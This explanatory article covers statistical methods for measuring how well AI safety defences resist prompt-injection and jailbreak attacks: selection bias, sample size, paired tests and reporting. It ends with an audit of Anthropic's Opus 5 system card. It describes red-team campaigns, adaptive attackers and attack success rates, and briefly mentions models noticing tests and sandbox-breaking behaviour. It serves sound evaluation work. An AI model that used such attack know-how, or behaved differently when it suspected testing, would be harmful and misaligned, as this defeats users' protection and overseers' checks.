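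The organisers then built a benchmark from the successful attacks, taking up to nine for each pair of model and scenario. They ran the resulting 2,679 attacks against all 13 models and two others. Attack success rates ranged from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B, an open Chinese model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the competition by a wide margin, had a rate of 45%, lower than both Qwen and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

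Attacks that had beaten robust models transferred widely. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten weak models seldom worked on more robust ones. Those that had beaten Qwen succeeded 25–64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit deeper weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler possible explanation is that attacks differ mainly in strength, so one strong enough to beat a robust model will usually beat a weak one too, whatever weakness it exploits. Participants could also adapt a trick that worked on one model for use on others, which would make attacks seem more transferable.

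Attacks collected on weak models are a poor test for strong ones. The organisers published 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen but no closed model. A company that used this set to test a new defence for one of those closed models would probably see a 0% attack success rate even if the defence did nothing. In the full benchmark, 344 of the attacks came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from Opus 4.5, so most of them have a success rate near zero against a model as robust as Opus. To compare two strong defences, a tester should start with attacks that have beaten other strong systems.

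### The bias from choosing attacks that beat one system

Selecting attacks because they succeed against one of the systems being compared makes that system look worse than it should. Suppose methods A and B are equally good. Of 1,000 attacks, 300 succeed against each, and an attack that succeeds against one is no more likely to succeed against the other. If the tester keeps only the 300 that succeed against A, the success rate is 100% against A and 30% against B. B's developer could then report a 70% reduction in attack success, even though B is no better than A.

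Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found this bias in tests of language understanding. They used one model at a time to filter out easy questions, then tested 18 models on what remained. Scores tended to fall for all the models, but they fell further for models that shared a base with the filtering model. The ranking also depended heavily on which model had done the filtering. On one test, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered the questions, and small differences in score could change the ranking.

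The filter also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human labellers disagreed. Similarly, a search in red teaming for requests on which the systems differ may favour borderline requests and responses that confuse the judge. Testers should check the requests and labels again after choosing the items.

A fair alternative is to attack both methods equally hard and keep every attack that beat either one. In the example, this gives 510 attacks, of which 300, or 59%, succeed against each method. If B were twice as good and only 150 attacks beat it, the tester would keep 405, and the rates would be 74% for A and 37% for B. The ratio is still two because the tester removes only the attacks that failed against both. Taking equal numbers of attacks that beat A and attacks that beat B would shrink the gap to about 65% and 58%.

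These figures hold only if an attack that worked once will always work again. In the Gray Swan reruns, many attacks failed even against the model they had originally beaten. Testers should therefore score both methods on fresh runs and exclude the successes used to select the attacks.

The Gray Swan benchmark includes attacks originally found against a model when it scores that model. At least half of the 44 attacks found against Opus 4.5 succeeded against it again, so they make up at least 22 of the roughly 67 successful attacks on it. If each model's score excluded the attacks found against it, the attack success rate would be at most 1.7% for Opus instead of 2.5%, and Gemini's would fall from 45% to 44% or slightly lower. The bias is small in percentage points, but for Opus it is about a third of the measured rate.

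Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, reduce this bias by using several models to choose the attacks. They collected 194,331 different attacks through an online game in which each player faced one of seven models. They reran all 10,935 successful attacks on all seven models, averaged the scores, and kept the seven highest-scoring attacks for each of 30 combinations of task and defence level. An attack that had succeeded by luck or because of a quirk in one model was unlikely to be kept. The final 210 attacks had a mean score of 0.56 out of 1, compared with 0.18 for the attacks they released to the public. A model outside the seven still has an advantage, because it was not used to choose the attacks.

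Choosing attacks by testing them on systems that aren't in the comparison avoids the problem more completely. *Jailbreak Distillation* does this, and also checks whether its test is biased against relatives of the models used to build it. Rebuilding the test without any Llama models barely changed the success rate on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, from 93.8% to 93.6%. This is weak evidence against bias, because a rate so close to 100% leaves little room for bias to show. On a hardened Llama model, the rate fell from 7.0% to 5.6%, a relative drop of one fifth but a difference of only seven prompts out of 500.

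### Holding back, freezing and replacing attacks

Testers should withhold whole families of attacks from a method's developers rather than a random sample. The Gray Swan results include 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that beat nine models in 21 scenarios. A random split would give developers some of these copies and withhold the rest. Kaur recommends reporting the success rate of withheld families alongside the main result.

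The tester should then freeze the set of attacks, the judge, the number of attempts and the rule for declaring a winner before running any of the methods under comparison. Otherwise it is too easy to drop an attack because the favoured method does badly against it. An adaptive attack has no fixed text to freeze, so the tester fixes the attackers, their budget and the feedback they get.

Test items become less useful as developers learn to block them or their prompts leak into training data. Bazinska and colleagues withheld their strongest attacks partly for this reason, and Gray Swan plans quarterly competitions with new scenarios. Replacing items can make new results hard to compare with earlier ones, so it helps to keep some old items that haven't leaked and run both the old and new versions of the test on a few of the same systems. Item response theory can then put scores from both versions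 on one scale, because it estimates a system's safety from whichever items it was tested on.

Replacing every prompt in a test can leave the ranking of models mostly unchanged. When Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues did this with their test, only about four of the 45 pairs of models changed order.

### Comparing effort when every method fails

With enough attempts, attackers may achieve every goal against every safety method. The attack success rate is then 100% for all the methods, but one method may still be much harder to beat than another. Testers can compare the effort attackers need to reach their first success, measured in attempts, hours or money.

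Leaving out goals that attackers never achieve can make a safety method look weaker than it is. Suppose two methods each face the same nine goals, with a limit of 100 attempts per goal. Against method A, the first successes come after 2, 4, 7, 11, 15, 22, 30, 45 and 60 attempts, so the median is 15. Against method B, they come after 6, 12, 20, 45 and 80 attempts, and attackers never achieve the other four goals. Leaving out those four gives B a median of 20, which makes it look only slightly better than A. Counting them as "more than 100" gives a median of 80. Nasr and colleagues' median for PIGuard leaves out such cases, so it probably understates how much the detector slowed attackers down.

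Average attempts per success doesn't measure how hard it is to find a flaw in a model. In the Gray Swan competition, participants needed about 200 attempts per success against Opus 4.5 and 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those successes include repeated uses of tricks that had already worked. A model with one easily reused flaw could have a low average even if the flaw took weeks to find.

Learning can also bias the comparison. Someone who has spent a day breaking method A may break method B in ten minutes with the same trick. Evaluators can randomly assign different people to each method, or have everyone attack both in random order.

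### Ranking methods and estimating risk

The attacks that best show which of two methods is safer usually give a poor estimate of the harm either would allow. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 attacks that represents what a service faces, 900 fail against both methods and 20 succeed against both. The other 80 succeed against only one method, 20 against A and 60 against B. The true attack success rates are therefore 4% for A and 8% for B.

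A tester who keeps only the 80 informative attacks will measure success rates of 25% for A and 75% for B. This ranks the methods correctly with fewer attacks, but the difference between them grows from 4 percentage points to 50. A company expecting 10,000 attacks a month might conclude that A would prevent 5,000 more successes than B, when the real figure is 400. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, selecting the attacks has changed the distribution of goals, so the rate now estimates a different probability.

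If the tester recorded how many attacks fell into each group, the original rates are easy to recover. For A, the rate is (20 + 0.25 × 80) / 1,000 = 4%. But this works only if the original 1,000 were representative, and public test sets may not be. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Prompts within the test sets resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. However, the real messages came from ordinary users, and real attackers may send something closer to the test prompts.

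The Gray Swan figures are also better for ranking than for estimating risk. Dziemian and colleagues call them an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injection, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers would usually know less. But the rates are an upper bound only for attackers no more skilled than the participants, because they average over novices and failed experiments. A skilled attacker with the same information could succeed on a much larger share of attempts.

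The choice of test attacks can even change which method looks better. Method A may do better against many kinds of attack that are rare in practice, while method B does better against one kind that is common. A test that gives each kind equal weight would favour A, though B would prevent more harm. Testers with enough resources should compare methods on attacks chosen to separate them, estimate risk on a separate sample as close as possible to real attacks, and report the two results separately.

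## Choosing how many tests to run

In a small test, chance can hide the effect of a good defence. Suppose a defence halves the attack success rate, from 40% to 20%, and a red team attempts 20 goals with the defence on and 20 with it off. On average, the team will achieve 4 goals with the defence on and 8 with it off. But about one time in ten, it will achieve at least as many with the defence on as with it off. If the team attempts 100 goals with the defence on and 100 with it off, this almost never happens.

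### How the baseline sets the sample size

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They also accept a small chance, usually 5%, of announcing a difference when there is none. To compare two attack success rates, a tester needs roughly this many independent tests on each system:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)².

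Here p₀ and p₁ are again the rates without and with the defence. One "test" is one goal, attacked with as many attempts as the rules allow. The values z_α and z_β come from the normal curve. For a one-sided significance test for a fall in the rate, with a 5% false-alarm rate, z_α is 1.645. For 80% power, z_β is 0.84. The square of their sum is 6.18.

The part in square brackets measures how much the two results vary by chance. For a fall from 40% to 20%, it is 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40. Dividing by 0.2² gives 10, and multiplying by 6.18 gives 62 tests per system.

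| Fall in attack success rate | Tests per system | Expected successes without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% → 40% | 16 | 13 and 6 |
| 40% → 20% | 62 | 25 and 12 |
| 10% → 5% | 341 | 34 and 17 |
| 1% → 0.5% | 3,679 | 37 and 18 |

The relative reduction is 50% in every row, but the last row needs about 60 times as many tests as the second. At low rates, nearly every attack fails on both systems, so the evidence comes from the few that succeed. A tester needs about 37 successes at baseline to confirm a halving, and getting them takes about 3,700 tests at a 1% success rate. Stronger attacks can therefore save a lot of money, provided the defence works about as well against them.

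Smaller improvements also take more tests to detect. Detecting a fall in attack success rate from 40% to 30% takes 278 tests per system, more than four times as many as detecting a fall to 20%. A two-sided significance test, which can also detect a rise, requires about 27% more tests than a one-sided one, but it is the better choice if the defence might make attacks more successful.

Testers with a fixed number of goals can solve the formula for the smallest difference they could reliably detect. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of how often computer-using agents leak private information, reports that 117 cases are enough to detect a difference of 11.7 percentage points, and 50 cases a difference of 17.2 points. These differences look too small. The effect size behind the 11.7 points is right for comparing 117 cases with a known rate, but comparing two groups of 117 requires an effect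 about 1.4 times as large, because both rates are uncertain. The study's main differences are large enough to be detectable even after this correction.

### The size of public test sets

Kaur calculated the power of eight public test suites to detect a 50% reduction in the harm rate. If the rate starts at 1%, none of them reaches 80% power. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has 22.6% power, and HarmBench, with 400, has 18.7%. The largest suite, with 2,100, has 59.3%. If the rate starts at 8%, half of them reach 80%.

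Kaur assumed these harm rates for every suite, so the suites differ only by size in the calculation. A suite of strong attacks on a weak model would start from a much higher rate and need far fewer prompts. The eight suites also measure different things. One uses harmless prompts to test for needless refusals, and another is a multiple-choice quiz.

Researchers often use only part of a prompt set. Beyer and colleagues found that common safety sets hold 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers have cut them to 159, 100, 50 or 40, often without explaining the selection. If attackers succeed on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

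Beyer and colleagues also rechecked OpenAI's claim that its o1 model both refused more harmful requests and wrongly refused fewer harmless ones than earlier leading models. Reading the counts off a chart, they estimated that o1 responded safely to 274 of 313 harmful requests, compared with 247 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the models were equally safe, chance would produce a gap this large only 0.4% of the time (p = 0.004). On harmless requests, o1 responded properly to 232 of 250 and Claude to 222, a gap that chance would produce 12% of the time. The public data therefore supported only the claim about harmful requests, and only when an automatic judge scored the responses. Human labels gave safe rates of 92% and 90% (p = 0.38). The researchers add that OpenAI's larger internal tests do support its conclusion.

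Small test sets are still useful when an attack needs a lot of compute or the effect is large. One widely used attack, GCG, needs about 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt at its default settings, so running it on thousands of prompts is beyond most academic budgets. By the formula above, about 14 tests per system would be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 50%, though the formula is only approximate for such small numbers. Beyer and colleagues suggest that each new test set include a small fixed subset for trying out ideas, and that researchers use the full set for their main claims.

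### What zero successes prove

When every attack fails, the measured success rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%, which is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three. With no successes in 100 tests, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. With none in 520, the upper bound is 0.57%, or one in 174. At that rate, 57 of every 10,000 similar attacks on a service each month would succeed. The bound applies only to attacks like those in the test.

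To work out when a clean result should change anyone's mind, Kaur compares the hypothesis that the harm rate is p with the hypothesis that it is p/2.

| Harm rate p | Chance that 520 tests find nothing | Tests needed to keep that chance below 5% | Clean tests needed to shift the odds tenfold towards p/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 29,956 | 46,049 |

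Finding no successful attacks helps distinguish between two possible success rates only if the higher rate would probably have produced some successes. If the higher rate is 1%, a tester would expect about five successes in 520 tests, so finding none shifts the odds almost 14-fold towards a rate half as high. If the higher rate is 0.1%, finding none in 520 tests shifts the odds only 1.3-fold. No public suite in Kaur's audit is large enough to rule out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence.

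Whether a single success counts against a system depends on the rates being compared. One success in 520 tests favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of nearly seven, because a 1% rate would produce about five successes on average. The same result favours 0.1% over 0.05% by a factor of 1.5.

The number of prompts needed depends on the claim being tested. If none of AdvBench's 520 prompts succeeds, that supports the claim that these attacks succeed less than 1% of the time. Showing that a new model has halved a 1% rate would take far more, 3,679 prompts per model.

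### Comparing two methods on the same items

The sample sizes so far assume that each system is tested on its own random set of goals. Testers can usually measure the difference between two systems more precisely by attacking both with the same goals and comparing the results goal by goal. Some goals are easier than others against any system, and a paired comparison removes this source of noise.

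Suppose a test has 200 items. Attackers succeed on 40 items under both the old and the new safety method, on 15 only under the old one, and on 5 only under the new one. The attack success rate is 27.5% under the old method and 22.5% under the new one. The standard test for two separate samples gives p = 0.25, which is weak evidence of any difference.

The exact McNemar test uses only the 20 items on which the methods differ. If the methods were equally good, each of these items would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, would then be 4.1% (p = 0.04). The improvement is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 9.3. This is fairly good evidence that the new method is better, but not that it is much better.

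The sample size for a paired test depends on d, the share of items on which the methods differ. The number of items is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)² × (d − δ²) / δ²,

where δ is the difference between the two rates. With d at 10% and δ at 5 points, a one-sided test needs 241 shared items for 80% power. Separate samples would need about 924 items for each method. Testers can estimate d from a small pilot run.

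In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends paired analysis for language models generally, since even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions. If two systems' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5 across items, pairing halves the variance of the difference, and so halves the number of items needed. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but the paper's formula gives a half.) Readers can't do this analysis from two overall rates, so testers should keep and share the result for each item.

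### A paired test with reruns

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) used paired tests to check whether running fewer experts makes mixture-of-experts models less safe. These models contain many small networks, called experts, and send each piece of text through only a few of them. Running fewer experts saves time and barely affects ordinary accuracy scores. The researchers sent each model 472 harmful requests with a jailbreak that told it not to refuse, once with its usual number of experts and once with about two thirds of that number.

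On one model, Qwen1.5-MoE, the attack success rate rose from 46.6% to 65.0%. The change turned 101 safe responses harmful and 14 harmful responses safe, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The researchers also reran the unmodified model with the requests in a different order. They had switched off random sampling, but calculations on graphics chips can vary slightly with how the system groups requests. In the rerun, 20 verdicts changed, 9 from safe to harmful and 11 from harmful to safe, but the net change was less than half a point. Before attributing a few changed verdicts to a defence, evaluators should therefore check how many change without it.

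Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran each of seven models four times for each of three ways of presenting the requests, which gave 84 comparisons of a model with itself. The largest net change was 2.75 percentage points. Four of the 84 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 4.2, so the test gave about as many false alarms as it should.

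Reruns can also reveal an unusually high or low baseline run. On another model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, all four reruns gave a lower attack success rate than the first run, one of them by 3.6 points. Using four experts instead of six gave a rate 0.6 points below the first run but 1.2 points above the average of all five runs. Neither difference is large enough to matter, but a developer who ran the baseline once might have reported a small safety gain.

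The researchers' remedy, SafeStart, runs all the usual experts on the prompt and the first eight pieces of the response. To show that this restores safety, they tested whether they could rule out a rise of more than 3 points over the original model. Finding no significant difference would not have been enough, because a small test often misses a real one. On 889 new requests, with the analysis fixed in advance, SafeStart met this standard on two of three models. On the third, the estimated rise was 2.6 points, and a rise of more than 3 remained plausible.

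### Tests that are not independent

All these calculations assume that each item gives separate information. Test sets often contain many prompts built from one template, and if a model refuses one version it will probably refuse the others. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If ρ is 0, prompts in a group are no more alike than any others, and if ρ is 1, they always give the same result.

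Suppose 520 prompts come from 52 templates, ten from each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. If none of the attacks succeeds, the upper bound on the true rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. Kaur treats this adjustment as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

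The loss can be much greater in practice. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation within prompts was 0.171 and the design effect 5.15, so the responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. The published confidence intervals should have been about 2.3 times as wide. The audit discloses this, and its main findings held up in a reanalysis by prompt. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40–60% too small.

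However many responses a tester samples from the same prompt, together they give no more information than 1/ρ independent responses would, where ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. Miller gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. After the first few repeats, new prompts are usually a better use of the budget.

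Repeated sampling of each prompt is more useful when a claim is only about the prompts in the test. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. More samples per question can make the first estimate as precise as a tester likes. They also make the verdict on each prompt more reliable. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the safety verdict on a single response from Llama 3.1 8B differed from the majority verdict across 20 responses for about 7.5% of prompts.

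Having the same judge rate an answer again adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of one answer by the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

Testers also need to use the same unit in the numerator and denominator of a success rate. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which found a response worse than a standard refusal for four of 328 prompts, or 1.2% (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Dividing four by 1,640 would give 0.24%, which is meaningless because the four are prompts, and each may have produced several harmful responses. The report doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate how often a user would receive one.

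Adaptive attacks are the extreme case, because a whole campaign counts as one trial. If five red-teamers, working separately, each send 1,000 messages and all fail, the success rate per campaign could still be as high as 45%. Treating the messages as 5,000 independent tests would wrongly give an upper bound of 0.06%.

A campaign can still provide far more evidence than a single prompt. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. Kaur calculates that one failure by this campaign gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response would give in deciding between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. For rare harms, a few independent campaigns that distinguish well between unsafe and acceptable systems are therefore more useful than a longer list of prompts.

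### Picking the best of many comparisons

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single comparison. A team that makes 21 independent comparisons between equally safe systems has a 66% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. If it publishes only that one, it will mislead readers even though the calculation is correct.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues faced this problem because they ran 21 tests, covering seven models and three ways of presenting the requests. They used Holm's correction, which sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/21, the next with 0.05/20, and so on until one exceeds its limit. A rise of 5.3 points on OLMoE had a p-value of 0.018, which would have been significant in a single test, but it ranked eleventh, where the limit was 0.0045. The researchers disclose that they chose these 21 tests after seeing results for two models, including Qwen1.5-MoE,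 the model behind their largest finding. This would have weakened that finding, but they repeated it on the 889 new requests, where the rise was 21.4 points.

A team comparing five defences with one another has ten pairs to test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, tests every pair and corrects for all of them, so a user can't correct only for the comparisons that look interesting.

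Choosing the option with the best test result also exaggerates how good it is. Suppose a developer tests 20 filters that have no effect, each on a fresh sample of 100 goals, and the true attack success rate is 40% every time. The lowest of the 20 measured rates will be about 31% on average, so the developer could report a relative reduction of almost a quarter.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect on public leaderboards for AI models. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, they estimate that luck adds 0.9 percentage points to the leaders' score of 79.2%. In 2025 the top score rose 13 times, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 leaderboards, the estimated boost from luck ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. These leaderboards measure ability, but the same effect will occur with any noisy score, including an attack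 success rate.

The simplest protection is to choose the defence on one set of goals and measure it on another, as when tuning a defence's settings. When Xu and colleagues split their tasks this way, the winner's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points on average. Their statistical correction reduced the error to 0.73 points, so it is useful when there are too few goals to split. A red team that can write new goals should rerun both the winning defence and the baseline on them, because the original baseline may have been high by luck.

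## Reporting a result and checking someone else's

Readers can't verify a safety gain unless the developer reports the information needed to recompute it. Most of this information fits in a few table rows and a paragraph of description.

### What to report

A report of an attack success rate should include:

- both raw rates, with the counts behind them, because a 60% reduction could mean that successes fell from 50 to 20 or from 5 to 2, and the second is much weaker evidence;
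- the baseline, meaning the exact system and settings behind the comparison rate, because a gain over last year's model is different from the effect of one defence;
- the threat model, because a rate achieved by attackers who could read every reply is a poor guide to what others could do;
- the number of attempts per goal and what counts as an attempt, because a defence can look strong at ten attempts and useless at a thousand;
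- the judge's error rates on each system, because false positives can outnumber real successes when the true rate is low;
- how the attackers developed their attacks, including which systems they practised on, because old attacks often fail on new systems that are just as weak;
- results on controls, above all the same attacks on an undefended system, because attacks that fail there too can't show that a defence works;
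- confidence intervals based on the number of independent goals or campaigns, because 2,800 attempts at 14 goals still cover only 14 goals;
- the cost in usefulness at the same settings, because a system can stop more attacks simply by refusing more.

Leaving out the false positive rate can make a sensible change look like a mistake. In February 2026, Anthropic compared old and new safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6 when it browses the web. Attacks succeeded in 1 of 389 scenarios (0.26%) with the old safeguards and 3 (0.77%) with the new ones. But the new safeguards had a false positive rate 15 times lower in real traffic, which may well justify attacks succeeding in two more scenarios.

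The opposite omission is also common. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and described the safeguards as equally robust. To check these claims, a reader would need the two block rates and the success rates of the same attacks on both versions.

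Stating in advance what result would count as a failure also helps. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reviews Anthropic's tests of the same model's biology and hacking skills and asks what results would have changed the company's mind. The scores rise with each release, and it is unclear how high they would have to go.

### Auditing the claim for Opus 5

In July 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5, a document describing the developer's tests of the new model. In it, Anthropic claims that Opus 5 resists prompt injection better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The evidence includes results from the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers.

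| Attempts | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Difference | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.3 points | 60% | 0.40 |
| Up to 15 | 5.5% | 2.0% | 3.5 points | 64% | 0.35 |

Opus 5 does better on every measure, but the single-attempt figures are rounded too coarsely to show by how much. Before rounding, the 0.2% could have been anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, and the 0.5% anything from 0.45% to 0.55%, so the relative reduction could be anywhere from 44% to 73%. Rounding barely affects the reduction for 15 attempts, which must be between 62% and 65%.

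The baseline is an older model, so the gain reflects everything that changed between the two releases. Anthropic tested both models without the extra safeguards in its products. That is the right choice for comparing the models themselves, but customers who use them with safeguards may see a different gain.

The attacks came from a competition with 28 scenarios, in which participants tried to make agents leak private data, destroy files or send money. The benchmark consists of 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. The competition took place in early 2026, before Anthropic released Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, so this is a static attack set for both. Anthropic rightly discloses a selection bias in the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which isn't directly comparable because participants had attacked that model in the competition.

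Anthropic doesn't say in the card whether it trained Opus 5 on attacks from the competition, though it does say that the environments in a separate browser test never appeared in training. The omission matters because developers may have had early access to this kind of material. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-authored Dziemian and colleagues' report on the earlier competition.

Anthropic gives margins of error for some other tests, such as those on election questions, but not for these rates. As a rough estimate, if each of the 1,130 attacks ran once, the single-attempt rates would correspond to about six successes against Opus 4.8 and two against Opus 5. Two equally robust models would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time.

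The number of scenarios also limits the evidence. If the 15-attempt rates are averages over the 28 scenarios, 5.5% is equivalent to attackers always succeeding in about one and a half scenarios, and 2.0% to about half of one. If all the successes came from three scenarios, with 15-attempt rates of 51% against Opus 4.8 and 19% against Opus 5, a 95% interval for the gain across similar scenarios would run from about −0.5 to 7.3 points. The interval would be much narrower if the gain was spread evenly over all 28. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the 28 pairs of rates, which would not reveal how the attacks work.

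The card also doesn't explain how the benchmark's judge decides whether an attack succeeded. A judge that wrongly counted one failed attack in 500 as a success would produce a 0.2% success rate even if every attack failed. hugobowne reports in *Gray Swan* that the company and Anthropic found and corrected grading problems in an older benchmark before publishing results for Claude Mythos Preview.

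Some other explanations for the gain look less likely. Opus 5 completed 99.82% of harmless or dual-use requests in a coding test, the same as Opus 4.8, so it doesn't seem to have become safer by refusing more. In separate alignment tests, Opus 5 said it was being tested less often than Opus 4.8 did, so the gain also seems less likely to come from recognizing tests. Neither result comes from the injection benchmark, so both are only indirect evidence.

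### Evidence from adaptive attacks

Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues on the limits of static benchmarks and adds three tests with stronger attackers. These are the results without safeguards and with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, Opus 4.8 → Opus 5 | Scenarios with a success, Opus 4.8 → Opus 5 |
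|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% → 0.56% | 23 → 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% → 0.54% | 7 → 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5% → 3.70% | 81 → 11 of 129 |

The relative reductions are 88–92% when measured by attempts, larger than on the IPI benchmark, but the reduction in coding is only 43% when measured by scenarios. Individual injections seldom succeeded against Opus 5 in coding, but with 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in a third of the scenarios.

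The attacks in the coding test were "adaptive" only in a qualified sense, because Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack tool, had practised on an earlier set of models in the same 40 scenarios before attacking the newer ones. If Opus 4.8 was in that earlier set, the test is biased against it. An attacker that had practised on Opus 5 might also have succeeded more than 0.56% of the time. For previous models, Anthropic had reported a live bug bounty in which people attacked the latest model directly, but the one for Opus 5 was not ready when the card came out.

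Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact deployment or make many attempts without risking detection.

The browser test also shows that a low score on the IPI benchmark can be a poor guide to how well a model resists tailored attacks. Claude Mythos 5 had the second-lowest IPI rate in Anthropic's comparison, 2.6% within 15 attempts, yet attacks by professional red-teamers succeeded in 71 of the 129 browser environments. Claude Sonnet 5 had a higher IPI rate, 5.9%, but those attacks succeeded in only 9 environments. Opus 5 was the most robust model on the IPI benchmark but clearly behind Sonnet 5 on the browser test.

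With "auto mode" on, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 environments. Auto mode combines probes, which look for injected instructions in incoming material, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. It also reduced the number of environments where attacks succeeded from 71 to zero for Mythos 5 and from 81 to one for Opus 4.8. This suggests that Opus 5's result is mostly due to the safeguards, although The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents it as a possible breakthrough for the model. The result is also compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of similar environments.

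The claim that Opus 5 is harder to hijack than Opus 4.8 is well supported. Opus 5 did better in every test, and chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 81 browser environments to 11. The evidence for the 0.2% figure is much weaker, and the figure isn't a reliable predictor of how often real attacks will succeed.

### Why Opus 4.6 scored both 0% and 78.6%

The results in the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 vary much more widely. In coding, Shade failed every time, even with 200 attempts per goal and no safeguards. In computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface, attacks on the model with extended thinking succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Safeguards reduced these rates to 9.7% and 57.1%.

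Anthropic had asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker for the computer-use test, so VentureBeat isn't quite right to describe this as moving the "same attack" from a coding environment to a graphical one. The old attacker was no longer informative for computer use because it had never succeeded there against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, and it never succeeded against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking either. Changing the attacker therefore raised the success rate from 0% to 78.6% for the same model in the same kind of environment. Some of the difference between coding and computer use may also come from the attackers.

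The July card gives another reason to doubt the 0% in coding. By then, Shade succeeded against Opus 4.8, a later model, in 23 of 40 coding scenarios with extended thinking and 38 without it. Either Opus 4.8 was far less robust than Opus 4.6 or Shade had improved a lot. Running the July attacker on Opus 4.6 would show which.

A reader could make a similar mistake by comparing browser results across the two cards. Attacks succeeded in 0.29% of attempts against Opus 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. But Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 with an automated attacker in 389 scenarios, and Opus 4.8 with professional red-teamers' attacks in a different set of 129 scenarios.

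The percentages also show how small the computer-use test was. The rates of 78.6% and 57.1% correspond to 11 and 8 out of 14, which matches the 14 scenarios in the July version. Attacks therefore succeeded in three fewer scenarios with the safeguards. Even if the safeguards protected exactly those three and made no others vulnerable, a paired test gives p = 0.25. The fall from 17.8% to 9.7% on one attempt is better evidence that the safeguards help, because it uses the results of many attempts in each scenario.

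### What recent cards disclose

In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed what its prompt-injection tests measure. When some of its classifiers block a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the tests now include this fallback. The results should be closer to what users will experience, but readers can't compare them directly with July's results for the model alone. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 its most robust model so far on the IPI benchmark.

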